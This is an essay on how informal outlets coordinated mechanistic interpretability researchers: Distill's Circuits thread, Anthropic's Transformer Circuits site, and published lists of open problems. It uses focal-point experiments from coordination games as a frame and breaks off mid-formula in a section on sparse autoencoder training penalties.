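# How informal outlets and problem lists coordinated interpretability researchers

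## Why scattered researchers need a shared reference point

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Engineers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Interpretability researchers want to find out which parts of the network detect which things, and how those parts combine to produce an output.

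A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads ABABA and predicts B. The model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, search for an earlier A and look up what followed it.

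Researchers cannot simply read features off single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. To separate these features, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

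### A small field in several places

Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where Olah later worked, describes him as one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme on what happens inside AI models. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin estimated that the field had grown from "probably a handful" of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds.

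Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, had also been analysing language models since about 2016. They had a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. But Olah's programme began in computer vision, and when its followers turned to language models, they did not join the NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 Olah's followers shared most of their work on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and that many NLP researchers did not know this second community existed. Newcomers had trouble too. As late as April 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were "scattered in a blog or list format".

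### The coordination problem

A researcher in 2020 might work out how one group of neurons detects curves. If nobody else studies that network, nobody is likely to check the result or build on it, and no employer is looking for someone who knows about it. If twenty others are working on the same topic, the result is much more valuable. So the best topic depends partly on its own merits and partly on what other researchers will choose, and they face the same problem.

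Suppose each of forty researchers can either work alone on their own topic, for a benefit of 30, or join a shared topic, for a benefit of 2 for each other person working on it. The two options are equal when 15 others work on the shared topic, so joining is better only for a researcher who expects more than 15 others.

Two outcomes are stable. If all forty work alone, each gets 30, and anyone who switches to the shared topic gets 0 because nobody else is there. If all forty work on the shared topic, each has 39 colleagues and gets 78, and anyone who leaves drops to 30. Everyone prefers the shared topic, but if all are working alone, no one can bring about the change by switching alone. There is a tipping point between the two outcomes. Once sixteen people are on the topic, an outsider does better by joining, which brings 32, and each arrival makes joining more attractive to the next person.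 With only fourteen, each gets 26, less than they would get working alone, so people leave until the group is gone.

Suppose a funder writes privately to each of the forty researchers, recommending that they switch from working alone to the shared topic. All forty receive the letter, but none of them knows who else did. A researcher who guesses that ten others got one, and is certain that all ten will act on it, expects a payoff of 20 from joining and keeps working alone. The other thirty-nine reason the same way, so nobody switches.

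A second private letter, telling the recipient that all forty people received the first, helps only a little. The recipient now knows that the others have the recommendation, but not whether they know how widely it was sent. They may still think only ten people received it, in which case they will stay put, and so should the recipient. Each additional letter resolves one doubt about what the others know but leaves another.

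If all forty researchers can see a notice on a wall, and can see one another reading it, its content becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of this idea in his book *Convention* (1969). A reader of the notice can work out that even if only 40 percent of the other 39 follow it, joining is worth about 31, slightly more than working alone, and that the others can work this out too. Ignoring the notice is still the right choice if everyone expects everyone else to ignore it, but the notice gives them a reason, visible to all, to expect otherwise.

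### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. One of his cases, which *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reprints, is a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on where to meet. Schelling thought they had a good chance of finding each other. Each looks for a place so obvious that each will be "sure that the other is sure" of it. The man knows that his wife is trying to guess where he will go, so he does not try to guess where she would like to go.

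Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it, with no need to agree beforehand. He located it in "each person's expectation of what the other expects him to be expected to do", a line that *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a review of later experiments, quotes at its head. A focal point need not be the best option. Schelling compared finding one to finding a key, where any key that both sides recognise as the key becomes the key.

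Which meeting place seems obvious depends on people's shared habits. In the 1950s Schelling asked people, many of them students at Yale, where they would meet someone in New York, and a large share answered the information desk at Grand Central Station, under the clock. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, he explained that most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students, who no longer shared that habit, almost never gave the same answer. Interpretability researchers in 2020 were in a comparable position, since someone who had come through NLP conferences and someone who had come through online forums would have looked for each other in different places.

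An anchor outlet gives a research community a shared reference point. It is a publication channel that most members read and expect the others to have read. Interpretability researchers have had four kinds of outlets: the online journal Distill, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, the discussion site Alignment Forum, and published lists of open problems. Distill and Anthropic both ran research threads, which are growing series of short, early-stage articles on one narrow topic, collected in one place.

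### What happens when interests differ

The couple in the department store do not care where they meet. Schelling believed that focal points would also work for people who do care, provided that both gain much more from coordinating than from getting their own way. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* and found evidence against it.

In their simplest experiment, each student in a class was paired at random with an anonymous classmate and circled X or Y on a sheet of paper. Both students got $5 if their choices matched and nothing if they didn't. The only difference between the options was that X is the more prominent letter, and that was enough for 76 percent to choose it. At that rate, two students drawn at random would match 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins.

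The experimenters then made the payoffs slightly unequal. Matching on X now gave $5 to one player and a little more to the other, and matching on Y swapped the amounts. Both players knew this, and a mismatch still paid nothing. Isoni and colleagues report results for three sizes of the larger payment.

| Payments for a match | Share choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
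| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Ten cents was enough to push the matching rate below that of coin tosses, though the reason differs between the rows. At $6, 61 percent of the players whom X favoured chose X, but only 33 percent of the others did, according to the figures restated in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015). Each side leaned towards its own advantage. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, so the two sides failed to match because each deferred to the other.

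Higher stakes did not help people coordinate when their payoffs differed slightly in an experiment by Parravano and Poulsen. They tested 288 students in Norwich, using the labels A and B and paying about 50 pence, £5 or £15 for a match. With equal payoffs, the expected matching rate was 75 percent at the lowest stake, 72 percent at the middle one and 96 percent at the highest. With payoffs in the ratio of five to six, it was about 50 percent at every stake. Withholding information about the payoffs does not help much either. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players in open conflict. Players who did not know which option favoured whom did better, though still not as well as players with nothing to disagree about.

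Focal points can still help people coordinate when their interests diverge, but how much they help depends on how people see the task. In a 2013 experiment that the 2020 review describes, two players each claimed valuable discs on a grid and got nothing if they claimed the same one. The natural cue was to take the nearer disc. With discs of equal value, players collected 84 percent of the available money with this cue and 47 percent without it. With discs worth 6 and 5, the figures were 65 and 49 percent. With discs worth 10 and 1, they were 37 and 35 percent, so the cue had stopped helping. A later experiment separated unequal gains from conflicting preferences by using a game in which one player earned more than the other whichever way they coordinated. Players agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome, which led Isoni and colleagues to name conflict of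 interest as the main disruptor.

This matters for AI laboratories because each has its own models, its own tools and a head start on some topic, and would like the others to work on that topic too. Suppose the forty researchers are split evenly between two laboratories that prefer different topics. Each researcher gets 2 for every colleague on the same topic, plus a bonus of 3 for working on their employer's preferred topic. If each laboratory keeps to its favourite, every researcher has 19 colleagues and gets 41. A researcher who switched would have 20 colleagues but lose the bonus, and so get 40. Nobody switches, although each researcher would get at least 78 if all forty worked on either topic together. Without the bonus, a researcher would gain 2 by switching, and the split would not last. The experimental evidence suggests that laboratories wanting different topics is a bigger obstacle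 than one laboratory gaining more than the others from a common topic.

One-way communication can break such a deadlock, and it favours whoever has the audience. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, also covered in the 2020 review, coordination gave one player 600 points and the other 200, with the roles reversed at the alternative outcome. Without communication, pairs settled on the first player's preferred outcome 19 percent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message and the second could not reply, they settled on it 96 percent of the time. A laboratory that runs the one site everybody reads is in roughly the first player's position. It can bring a field together on a topic, and will tend to do so on its own topic. Economists have also modelled how people can give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

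These experiments used pairs of strangers who mostly decided once and without talking, whereas researchers talk to each other for years. Schelling argued that talking would not change much, because a negotiation with a deadline ends in a last moment when nobody can reply. An experiment in 2014 that gave players 90 seconds to exchange proposals only partly supported this. The players first made sure that no money went unclaimed, then made the shares as equal as they could, and used the cue only to settle who got the larger share. For laboratories in regular contact, a focal point may therefore affect whose topic they coordinate on more than whether they coordinate.

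### Tests for critical mass and for a reproducible lever

Critical mass is the level of participation above which a field keeps growing without further effort from its founders. Among the forty researchers, it is sixteen people. In a real field nobody can observe the payoffs, so a test has to rely on something countable. One candidate is the share of new work that comes from outside the founding groups, which in mechanistic interpretability are the Circuits thread team and the laboratory teams its members went on to form. A reasonable working test is that outsiders produce more than half of the new papers and posts, and that total output holds up when the founding groups publish less or change subject. The one-half threshold is a convention. The condition about total output is harder to meet and more informative, since outsiders could write most of the papers and still wait for the founders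 to choose the topics.

Renaming and funding can both distort the count. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", from the strict sense of finding causal mechanisms inside a model to a loose one that covers all interpretability research. They report that many NLP researchers adopted the label to signal that they were part of the conversation, so a rise in papers under that name may include people who were already doing similar work. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good, have given millions in grants for this research, and since 2021 a training programme called MATS has brought in many newcomers from outside machine learning. Authors who depend on such support are outside the founding groups, but their presence does not show that the field would grow without it.

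Take-up is a narrower measure that is more useful for a single outlet. It is the share of publicly proposed problems or methods on which others then do recorded work. Measuring it requires a list of every proposal, including those nobody pursued, because counting only the successes will make any outlet look influential.

A field could pass all these tests and still offer no guidance to anyone who wants to start another. Guidance requires a reproducible lever, an action that someone could deliberately repeat in another field and expect to have a similar effect. The action must be specific enough for a person without the founders' reputation or budget to carry out. At least one other group must have tried it, with failures recorded as well as successes, and there should be some reason to think the field would have grown less without it. The clock at Grand Central fails the first requirement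 because there was no deliberate action to repeat. It worked as a meeting place for students in the 1950s because of where the trains ran and how the colleges admitted their students, and nobody had arranged either for that purpose.

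## Distill and its Circuits thread, 2016 to 2021

Distill was an online journal of machine learning research with interactive articles, in which readers could change a model's settings and watch what happened. Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran it informally from 2016 and launched it formally on 20 March 2017.

Distill's editors wanted academic institutions to treat explanations, diagrams and interactive articles as real publications. On the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they complained that people who made such things often got credit only if they also wrote a conventional paper about them. Distill therefore adopted the formal features of a journal. Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, explained in the launch announcement, *Distill* (2017), that the journal had a serial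 number and was registered with the usual scholarly databases, so that Distill's authors could collect citations like anyone else.

Olah also worried about what he called research debt. When people rush out discoveries without explaining them well, everyone who comes later has to work them out again. His own blog had been read more than two million times, but he thought a personal blog gave its owner too much of the credit for joint work, and that a journal would be neutral.

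Distill also published papers that other outlets were reluctant to take. Sam Greydanus, who wrote for the journal and later helped edit it, pointed out in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) that a deep learning paper was hard to publish without a table of record-breaking scores. Interpretability research rarely produces such scores, so it suited Distill, whose editors were more interested in what a model was doing and why.

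Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project gave $125,000 to endow a prize for clear explanation, and DeepMind endorsed Distill on its website. The journal's editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs.

### Readers, citations and costs by 2018

In August 2018 the editors published a frank review of the journal's progress, *Distill Update 2018*. Distill had attracted more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views with only 12 papers. The papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which would have put Distill in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers. The average also implies fewer than 300 citations in all, so one or two popular articles could account for many of them.

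The number of people who opened a notebook gives a better idea of how many readers went on to do something. Several articles linked to notebooks, which are web pages where a reader can run and change the code behind a diagram. About 6,000 people had opened one, or around 3 percent of those who had viewed the articles containing the links.

Most researchers did not have the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors spent 20 to 80 hours per article teaching them. Some authors then waited a long time for a decision. The prize had attracted 59 submissions, including several entire lecture courses, and the editors had not yet chosen a winner. Few people did this kind of work, so editors and authors often knew each other, and the journal frequently had to find an independent editor to avoid a conflict of interest.

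Two ideas in the review point towards the thread format. The editors hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics. They also worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back early results, and were looking for a way to publish those results sooner.

### How a thread worked

Distill opened the Circuits thread in March 2020, after Olah and Carter had both joined OpenAI. Under the rules on the thread's page, a contributor would choose a single circuit or a small family of features, a topic too small for an ordinary machine learning paper. They could discuss it with others in an open Slack channel, where anyone who wanted to help but did not know where to start could ask for a small project.

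Prospective authors proposed articles in the same channel. Previous contributors to the thread decided whether to include each one, and if they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. Distill added accepted articles to a growing page, where the editors also planned to publish critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields. Distill warned readers on the page to treat everything in the thread as early, exploratory research.

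The editors described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. They thought it might be great or terrible, and planned to try two threads, Circuits and one on self-organising systems, before deciding.

This arrangement made it easy to join the conversation, but the people who had started it still controlled what appeared. The opening article had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI, so unless they disagreed among themselves, the first outsider to propose an article would need approval from one company's staff.

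The thread's opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), gave readers three claims to test: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. It called all three speculative and its evidence for the third anecdotal. It also conceded that interpretability researchers had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. In response, it proposed studying pieces of networks small enough for a definite test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

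Soon after *Zoom In* came out in 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in a post that its claims were concrete and testable, and that people might be able to build a field on them.

### Dividing up one vision model

Nearly all the work concerned one network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. The thread's organisers considered its roughly 10,000 neurons a large number but manageable for a group, and proposed studying them one by one.

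The network's weights no longer changed, so a researcher at OpenAI and a student at home could both study the same neuron, such as 4e:55. Anyone could check another person's finding without repeating the work on a slightly different network. An early article in the thread sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network, into families and offered the list as a download. Newcomers could use it to see which neurons still needed attention.

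Findings about one layer also helped researchers understand the next. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total if it is positive. The network applies this calculation across the whole image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

Once one researcher has established that a neuron detects short curves, another can use that finding to study a neuron in the next layer. Olah and colleagues examined a five-by-five grid of weights between two such neurons and found that the positive weights lay along a curve. The later neuron responds to short pieces of curve, all facing roughly the right way, at successive points along a longer one. Pieces facing the opposite way have negative weights and reduce its response. Someone who did not already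 know what the earlier neuron detected could not interpret these weights.

Contributors could also share methods. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors really detect curves:

- Images generated to excite the neurons as much as possible contain curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves.
- They respond to artificially drawn curves but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
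- When a researcher rotates an image, one detector falls silent and the detector for the next angle takes over.
- The weights leading into them amount to a method for finding curves.
- Later neurons use them to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- A researcher who sets the weights by hand, following this explanation, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

None of the checks in the list is specific to curves, so a newcomer could apply them to a different family of neurons. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) used several of them on 15 neurons that nobody had expected to find. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team found similar neurons about a third of the way through three other networks. This was some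 evidence that researchers who focused on one old network were not just studying a peculiarity of it, although it concerned a simple feature in an early layer.

The work was slow even when it was divided up. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported that they had expected to understand the ten neurons of the curve family in a week, but spent months on them. They had worried that the topic was too narrow for a paper, and concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. They thought a quick look was usually enough to learn what a family mainly does, so they considered a rough survey of the whole network much more realistic than a thorough one.

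A more basic problem was that many neurons could not be studied as separate units. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine them one at a time. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this as a major challenge in the opening article. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a significant barrier to the original project and uses sparse autoencoders to re-examine the early layers of the same network. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* does the same for later layers. Researchers were still using the thread's chosen network years after the thread had ended.

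### Nine articles and nine authors

The thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and produced nine articles:

1. *Zoom In* (March 2020) set out the three claims.
2. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families.
3. *Curve Detectors* (2020) examined how ten curve-detecting neurons behave.
4. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks learn many rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of the same feature.
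5. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (January 2021) examined the 15 texture-contrast neurons.
6. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) read the method of detecting curves from the weights and rebuilt it by hand.
7. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explained the team's techniques for displaying and simplifying weights.
8. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that when designers split a layer into parallel branches, related neurons gather in the same branch. As Dynamically Typed's *#63*, a newsletter issue, reported, all 30 curve-related features in one layer were in a single branch.
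9. *Weight Banding* (2021) investigated why weights in the final layer of common vision models form horizontal bands.

The thread page credits nine people: Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Ben Egan, Gabriel Goh, Swee Kiat Lim, Chris Olah, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss. Seven of them listed OpenAI as their affiliation on at least one article. The other two, Egan and Lim, both co-authored *Visualizing Weights*. Olah had written an accompanying notebook for that article in TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, and Egan and Lim wrote a version for PyTorch, a rival library.

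The article's credits don't record how they joined. They most likely came through the Slack channel, since writing a second version of a notebook is the kind of self-contained job that the thread page offered newcomers, and the article thanks several people from the channel for early comments. If so, the channel brought in very few authors, at most about one for every 300 members. Distill's Slack had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out and more than 600 by the end of January 2021, though the wording leaves it unclear whether these figures count the whole Slack or only the circuits channel.

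Two of the nine authors were outsiders, and outsiders contributed to one of the nine articles and led none. These shares are far below the one half that would suggest a field growing without its founders, and the thread stopped when the founding team stopped writing for it. The opening article looked forward to future articles involving Stefan Sietzen, an outsider who had taken up many of its ideas. Sietzen commented on drafts of at least four later articles but is not an author of any.

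Outsiders contributed more than the author lists show. Vincent Tjeng and Humza Iqbal, like Sietzen, appear repeatedly in the acknowledgements. Neuroscientists also influenced the methods. In 2019 Brian Wandell pressed the team on a weakness in how it measured neurons' responses and on the importance of studying neurons in families. Olah and colleagues thought this made the work much stronger.

But very little of this criticism reached readers, so they could see what the team had concluded but usually not where an informed critic disagreed. The thread page was supposed to list articles and expert comments together in order of publication, but it lists only the nine articles. *Branch Specialization* may be an exception, since it appears to include a comment from neuroscientists.

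The thread also took up a large part of the journal. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020*, an index of that year's publications, has 13 entries. Five belong to the Circuits thread, counting its introductory page, and Olah is an author of six of the 13. By then, Distill was not quite the neutral venue he had wanted in 2017.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite, and it did. Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021). Papers already under review and existing threads could continue.

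The most immediate reason was that several volunteers had burned out. The editors had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. They had since cut back, but each article still took a lot of effort, and they felt they were always falling short. Reviews had become slow and much like those of an ordinary journal, so the editors were no longer sure that authors gained enough to justify the wait.

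Distill's editors traced part of their burnout to conflicting goals. An editor would spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article, which was hard on both of them. The help also tended to come too late, because authors had already settled an article's basic structure by the time they submitted it. And the journal could not choose whom to mentor, since anyone could submit.

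Authors sometimes offered co-authorship to editors who had helped with their articles, and the editors thought it would often have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work. But a co-author cannot also judge an article independently, and critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors. Some saw the journal as a way to promote them. The editors replied that few people were interested in this kind of work, that those people naturally became both its authors and its editors, and that their articles were good for readers. Even so, they had held back several editors' articles that they thought worth publishing.

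The ML Anthology index shows that insiders wrote a high share of Distill's articles, which critics might have noticed. A high share would also be expected in a very small field with few qualified authors, so the figures cannot show whether favouritism contributed.

The editors also worried that someone who could run a better journal of this kind might never start one because Distill already existed. Another concern was that people held Distill up as a model for scientific publishing, although its own team no longer believed in the model and could not sustain the work. The editors considered handing the journal over, but felt that much of its value lay in an idiosyncratic vision and preferred to preserve it as it was.

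### The source of Distill's value

The founders had expected a journal to help by giving unusual work academic standing, but after four years they no longer believed this. They thought open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while publication in Distill did not sway conservative ones. The main obstacle for authors was the enormous effort and rare mix of scientific and design skills these articles required, rather than the lack of a venue.

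The editors still thought that Distill had done a great deal of good, and they put this down to four things:

- mentoring authors and potential authors
- providing the Distill template, a free web page design that many people used for articles published elsewhere
- excellent articles by individuals involved in Distill
- giving authors encouragement and a community

They suspected that being a journal got in the way of these benefits. They now recommended self-publishing most articles on separate websites, as the researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already done with the template.

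The judgement of Distill's founders is worth taking seriously. Founders seldom give up their own explanation for a project that others admire, and they had seen years of submissions and dealt with authors directly. But they relied on this experience and gave no figures on how hiring committees treated Distill articles. Nor did they compare the careers of Distill authors with those of people who published similar work elsewhere. They were also worn out by the journal when they wrote.

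Their conclusion leaves open whether Distill worked as a focal point. Distill could have failed to gain academic standing, which depends on whether universities count its articles, and still have become an anchor outlet, one that researchers expect each other to have read. The million readers and the crowded Slack are consistent with this, though neither shows what readers believed about one another. Separate websites would give co-authors neutral ground, as the editors said, but would not give readers a common place to look. Ha's readers, for example, had to hear about his articles somewhere else.

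Distill's success would be hard to repeat because three of the four things behind it, mentoring, excellent articles and encouragement, depended on a few unusually skilled people who were willing to work unpaid. The fourth, the template, is easy to copy but does not bring an audience by itself.

In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, a research organisation, Oderinwale (2025) also finds that Distill's articles took a lot of work to produce. Each needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and the team never made its methods easy enough for others to adopt. Oderinwale treats Distill mainly as a place for explaining existing ideas, which fits its early articles better than the Circuits thread, where the team was reporting new research. But the essay also observes that the journal mostly served technical researchers, especially in interpretability.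 A journal with that readership could still bring one small field together, even if its reach was too narrow to reform scientific publishing.

Oderinwale disagrees with the editors about academic credit, arguing that academics are too busy for projects that do not advance their careers. Oderinwale calls for grants, recognised publication formats and better ways of measuring the influence of interactive work, and warns that without them outlets like Distill will mainly attract people from outside academia. The Circuits thread fits that pattern, since seven of its nine authors worked at OpenAI, which paid them to do this research. But OpenAI also gave them the time and technical support that the editors thought most authors lacked, so the thread does not settle the disagreement.

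Nearly four years after Distill's hiatus began, Oderinwale wrote that it still had no successor. If the main obstacle had been Distill discouraging competitors, as its editors feared, someone should have started a similar journal by then. The lack of one fits better with the editors' other explanation, that the work was too hard and too few people could do it. The Circuits thread did get a successor later in 2021, when Anthropic researchers started a site whose index, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists the Distill articles as the original thread. That site had paid staff and a narrower subject than Distill, and did not try to be a journal.

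## Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team published the first pages of its own site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on 17 December 2021, five and a half months after Distill's editors announced a hiatus. Chris Olah had moved to Anthropic by then. The team explained on the home page that it would once have submitted its articles to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, the team was following David Ha's example of making websites for research projects. It said it might later add collaborations with other institutions.

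Unlike Ha, the team published everything at one address, with a dated index that began with the Distill thread. Readers of that thread knew where to look for new work and could reasonably expect its other readers to look there too.

### From vision models to language models

Olah's group at OpenAI had studied a network that sorts photographs. Anthropic's team wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and other language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that nobody had yet attempted a project like the Distill thread for language models. They thought one was needed because developers kept discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, in models they had trained years earlier.

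Anthropic's researchers started with the simplest models they could. These had at most two layers and only attention, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention blocks with MLP blocks. In these models they found attention heads that continue patterns such as ABABA, which they named induction heads. They found that these heads form only in models with at least two attention layers. Outsiders could train models this small themselves, so they could check the results without access to Anthropic's systems.

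The new thread began with 25 authors, who all gave Anthropic as their affiliation, whereas two of the Distill thread's nine authors had come from outside OpenAI.

Alongside the paper, the team posted exercises on how networks implement algorithms and videos of what it called "very rough informal talks". It also released PySvelte, code for connecting Python to interactive diagrams on web pages. The team described Garcon, its tooling for studying large models, but newcomers could not use it.

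### What the site published

The *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed lists 54 items from December 2021 to 6 July 2026, not counting the link to Distill. Three later pieces bring the total to at least 57. From 2023, many of the items were *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes from the team.

| Year | Papers | Notes, essays, tools and cross-posts | *Circuits Updates* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
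| 2021 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 2025 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 3 | 3 | 3 | at least 9 |

Several items could be classed as either papers or notes, but the *Circuits Updates* are easy to identify. They account for nearly all the growth in the number of items between 2022 and 2024. Without them, the site's output was five items in 2021, four in 2022, five in each of the next two years, and twelve in 2025, including two cross-posts from another Anthropic blog.

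The total for 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how much finished research the team produced. The team published one full-length paper that year, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared with three in 2022, when it posted far less between papers. In the September 2025 *Circuits Updates*, the team called the series "monthly", but it never posted more than eight updates in a year, and it posted none between 26 November 2025 and 1 June 2026.

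### Remarks at a lab meeting

The team opens its updates by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting, not like a finished paper. Some of the notes are early versions of work the team expects to publish properly, and others are minor points it will probably never write up. Distill's editors had wanted a faster way to publish early results since 2018, and the updates took very little editing.

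The team could also use the site to report work that had gone badly. In the *Circuits Updates* of January 2024, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues described trying to understand very small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which they had expected to be easier than studying language models. They used dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, and found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit. But they could not tell whether the network used these templates or whether they had only found clusters of similar images. An accurate reconstruction needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. They eventually gave up on digits and went straight to language models.

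In the same update, Brian Chen and Olah explained why the team had put less effort into training models whose neurons each have one meaning. They had pushed a small language model to use very few neurons at a time, hoping that each would become easy to interpret. But one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", with no other neuron active to tell the two apart. The model used the strength of the firing to choose its prediction, favoring words such as "was" and "had" when the firing was weak and "acy" when it was strong.

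Chen and Olah showed how a single number x can carry several meanings in this way. Suppose a model gives three possible outputs the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, and favours the highest. The first output wins at x = 1, where the scores are 1, 0 and −3; the second wins at x = 2, where they are 2, 3 and 2; and the third wins at x = 3, where they are 3, 6 and 7. Chen and Olah thought this kind of coding would be even harder to work with than ordinary superposition. A student planning to train sparse models in January 2024 could learn of the problem in a few minutes, well before anyone would have written a paper about it.

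However, readers may act on advice that the team has barely tested. The January update also recommended a training technique called ghost grads, but the team had changed its mind about it by March.

The team also announced its plans in the updates. In January 2024 it said it had grown enough to work on a wider range of topics and would concentrate on three areas over the coming months. By April its main groups were working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. Researchers elsewhere could then work on one of these topics or avoid duplicating the work, and they knew that everyone else who followed the site had seen the same plan.

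### Seven problems for outsiders

Jermyn, Batson and Olah added a list of "Random Open Problems" to the January update. They would be glad to see outsiders take up these problems, either because the team did not expect to get to them soon or because several groups could usefully work on them at once. They set a low bar for inclusion and asked readers to treat the list as an off-the-cuff answer. It had six entries:

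1. Find surprising uses of attention in real models.
2. Explain even very simple attention circuits step by step, including what each head looks for, what information it retrieves and what happens as a result.
3. Build a toy model, resembling some part of a large language model, that learns to represent information without superposition.
4. Build a toy model whose neurons each have one meaning, compress it into a smaller model that uses superposition, and study the errors.
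5. Build a small attention-only model for a task that needs more working memory than its layers can easily pass along, and find out how it copes.
6. Build a toy language model in which superposition extends across layers.

Four of the six concern toy models, which a student can train without a company's computers. In the third, the team invited people to challenge its own assumptions by developing alternatives to the superposition hypothesis.

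Olah, Templeton and colleagues posed a seventh problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024, and gave much more detail. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of numbers x, the activity at one point in a language model, and converts it into feature activities y. From these it produces a reconstruction x′. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖y‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activities, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term depends on how the language model later uses the features.

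To measure that, they proposed a quantity called attribution. It multiplies a feature's activity by its gradient, which is the rate at which the language model's prediction error changes when that activity changes. A feature with an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 has an attribution of 0.6. Writing L for the prediction error, they suggested adding two penalties:

α‖y ⊙ ∇<sub>y</sub>L‖₁ + β|(x − x′) · ∇<sub>x</sub>L|

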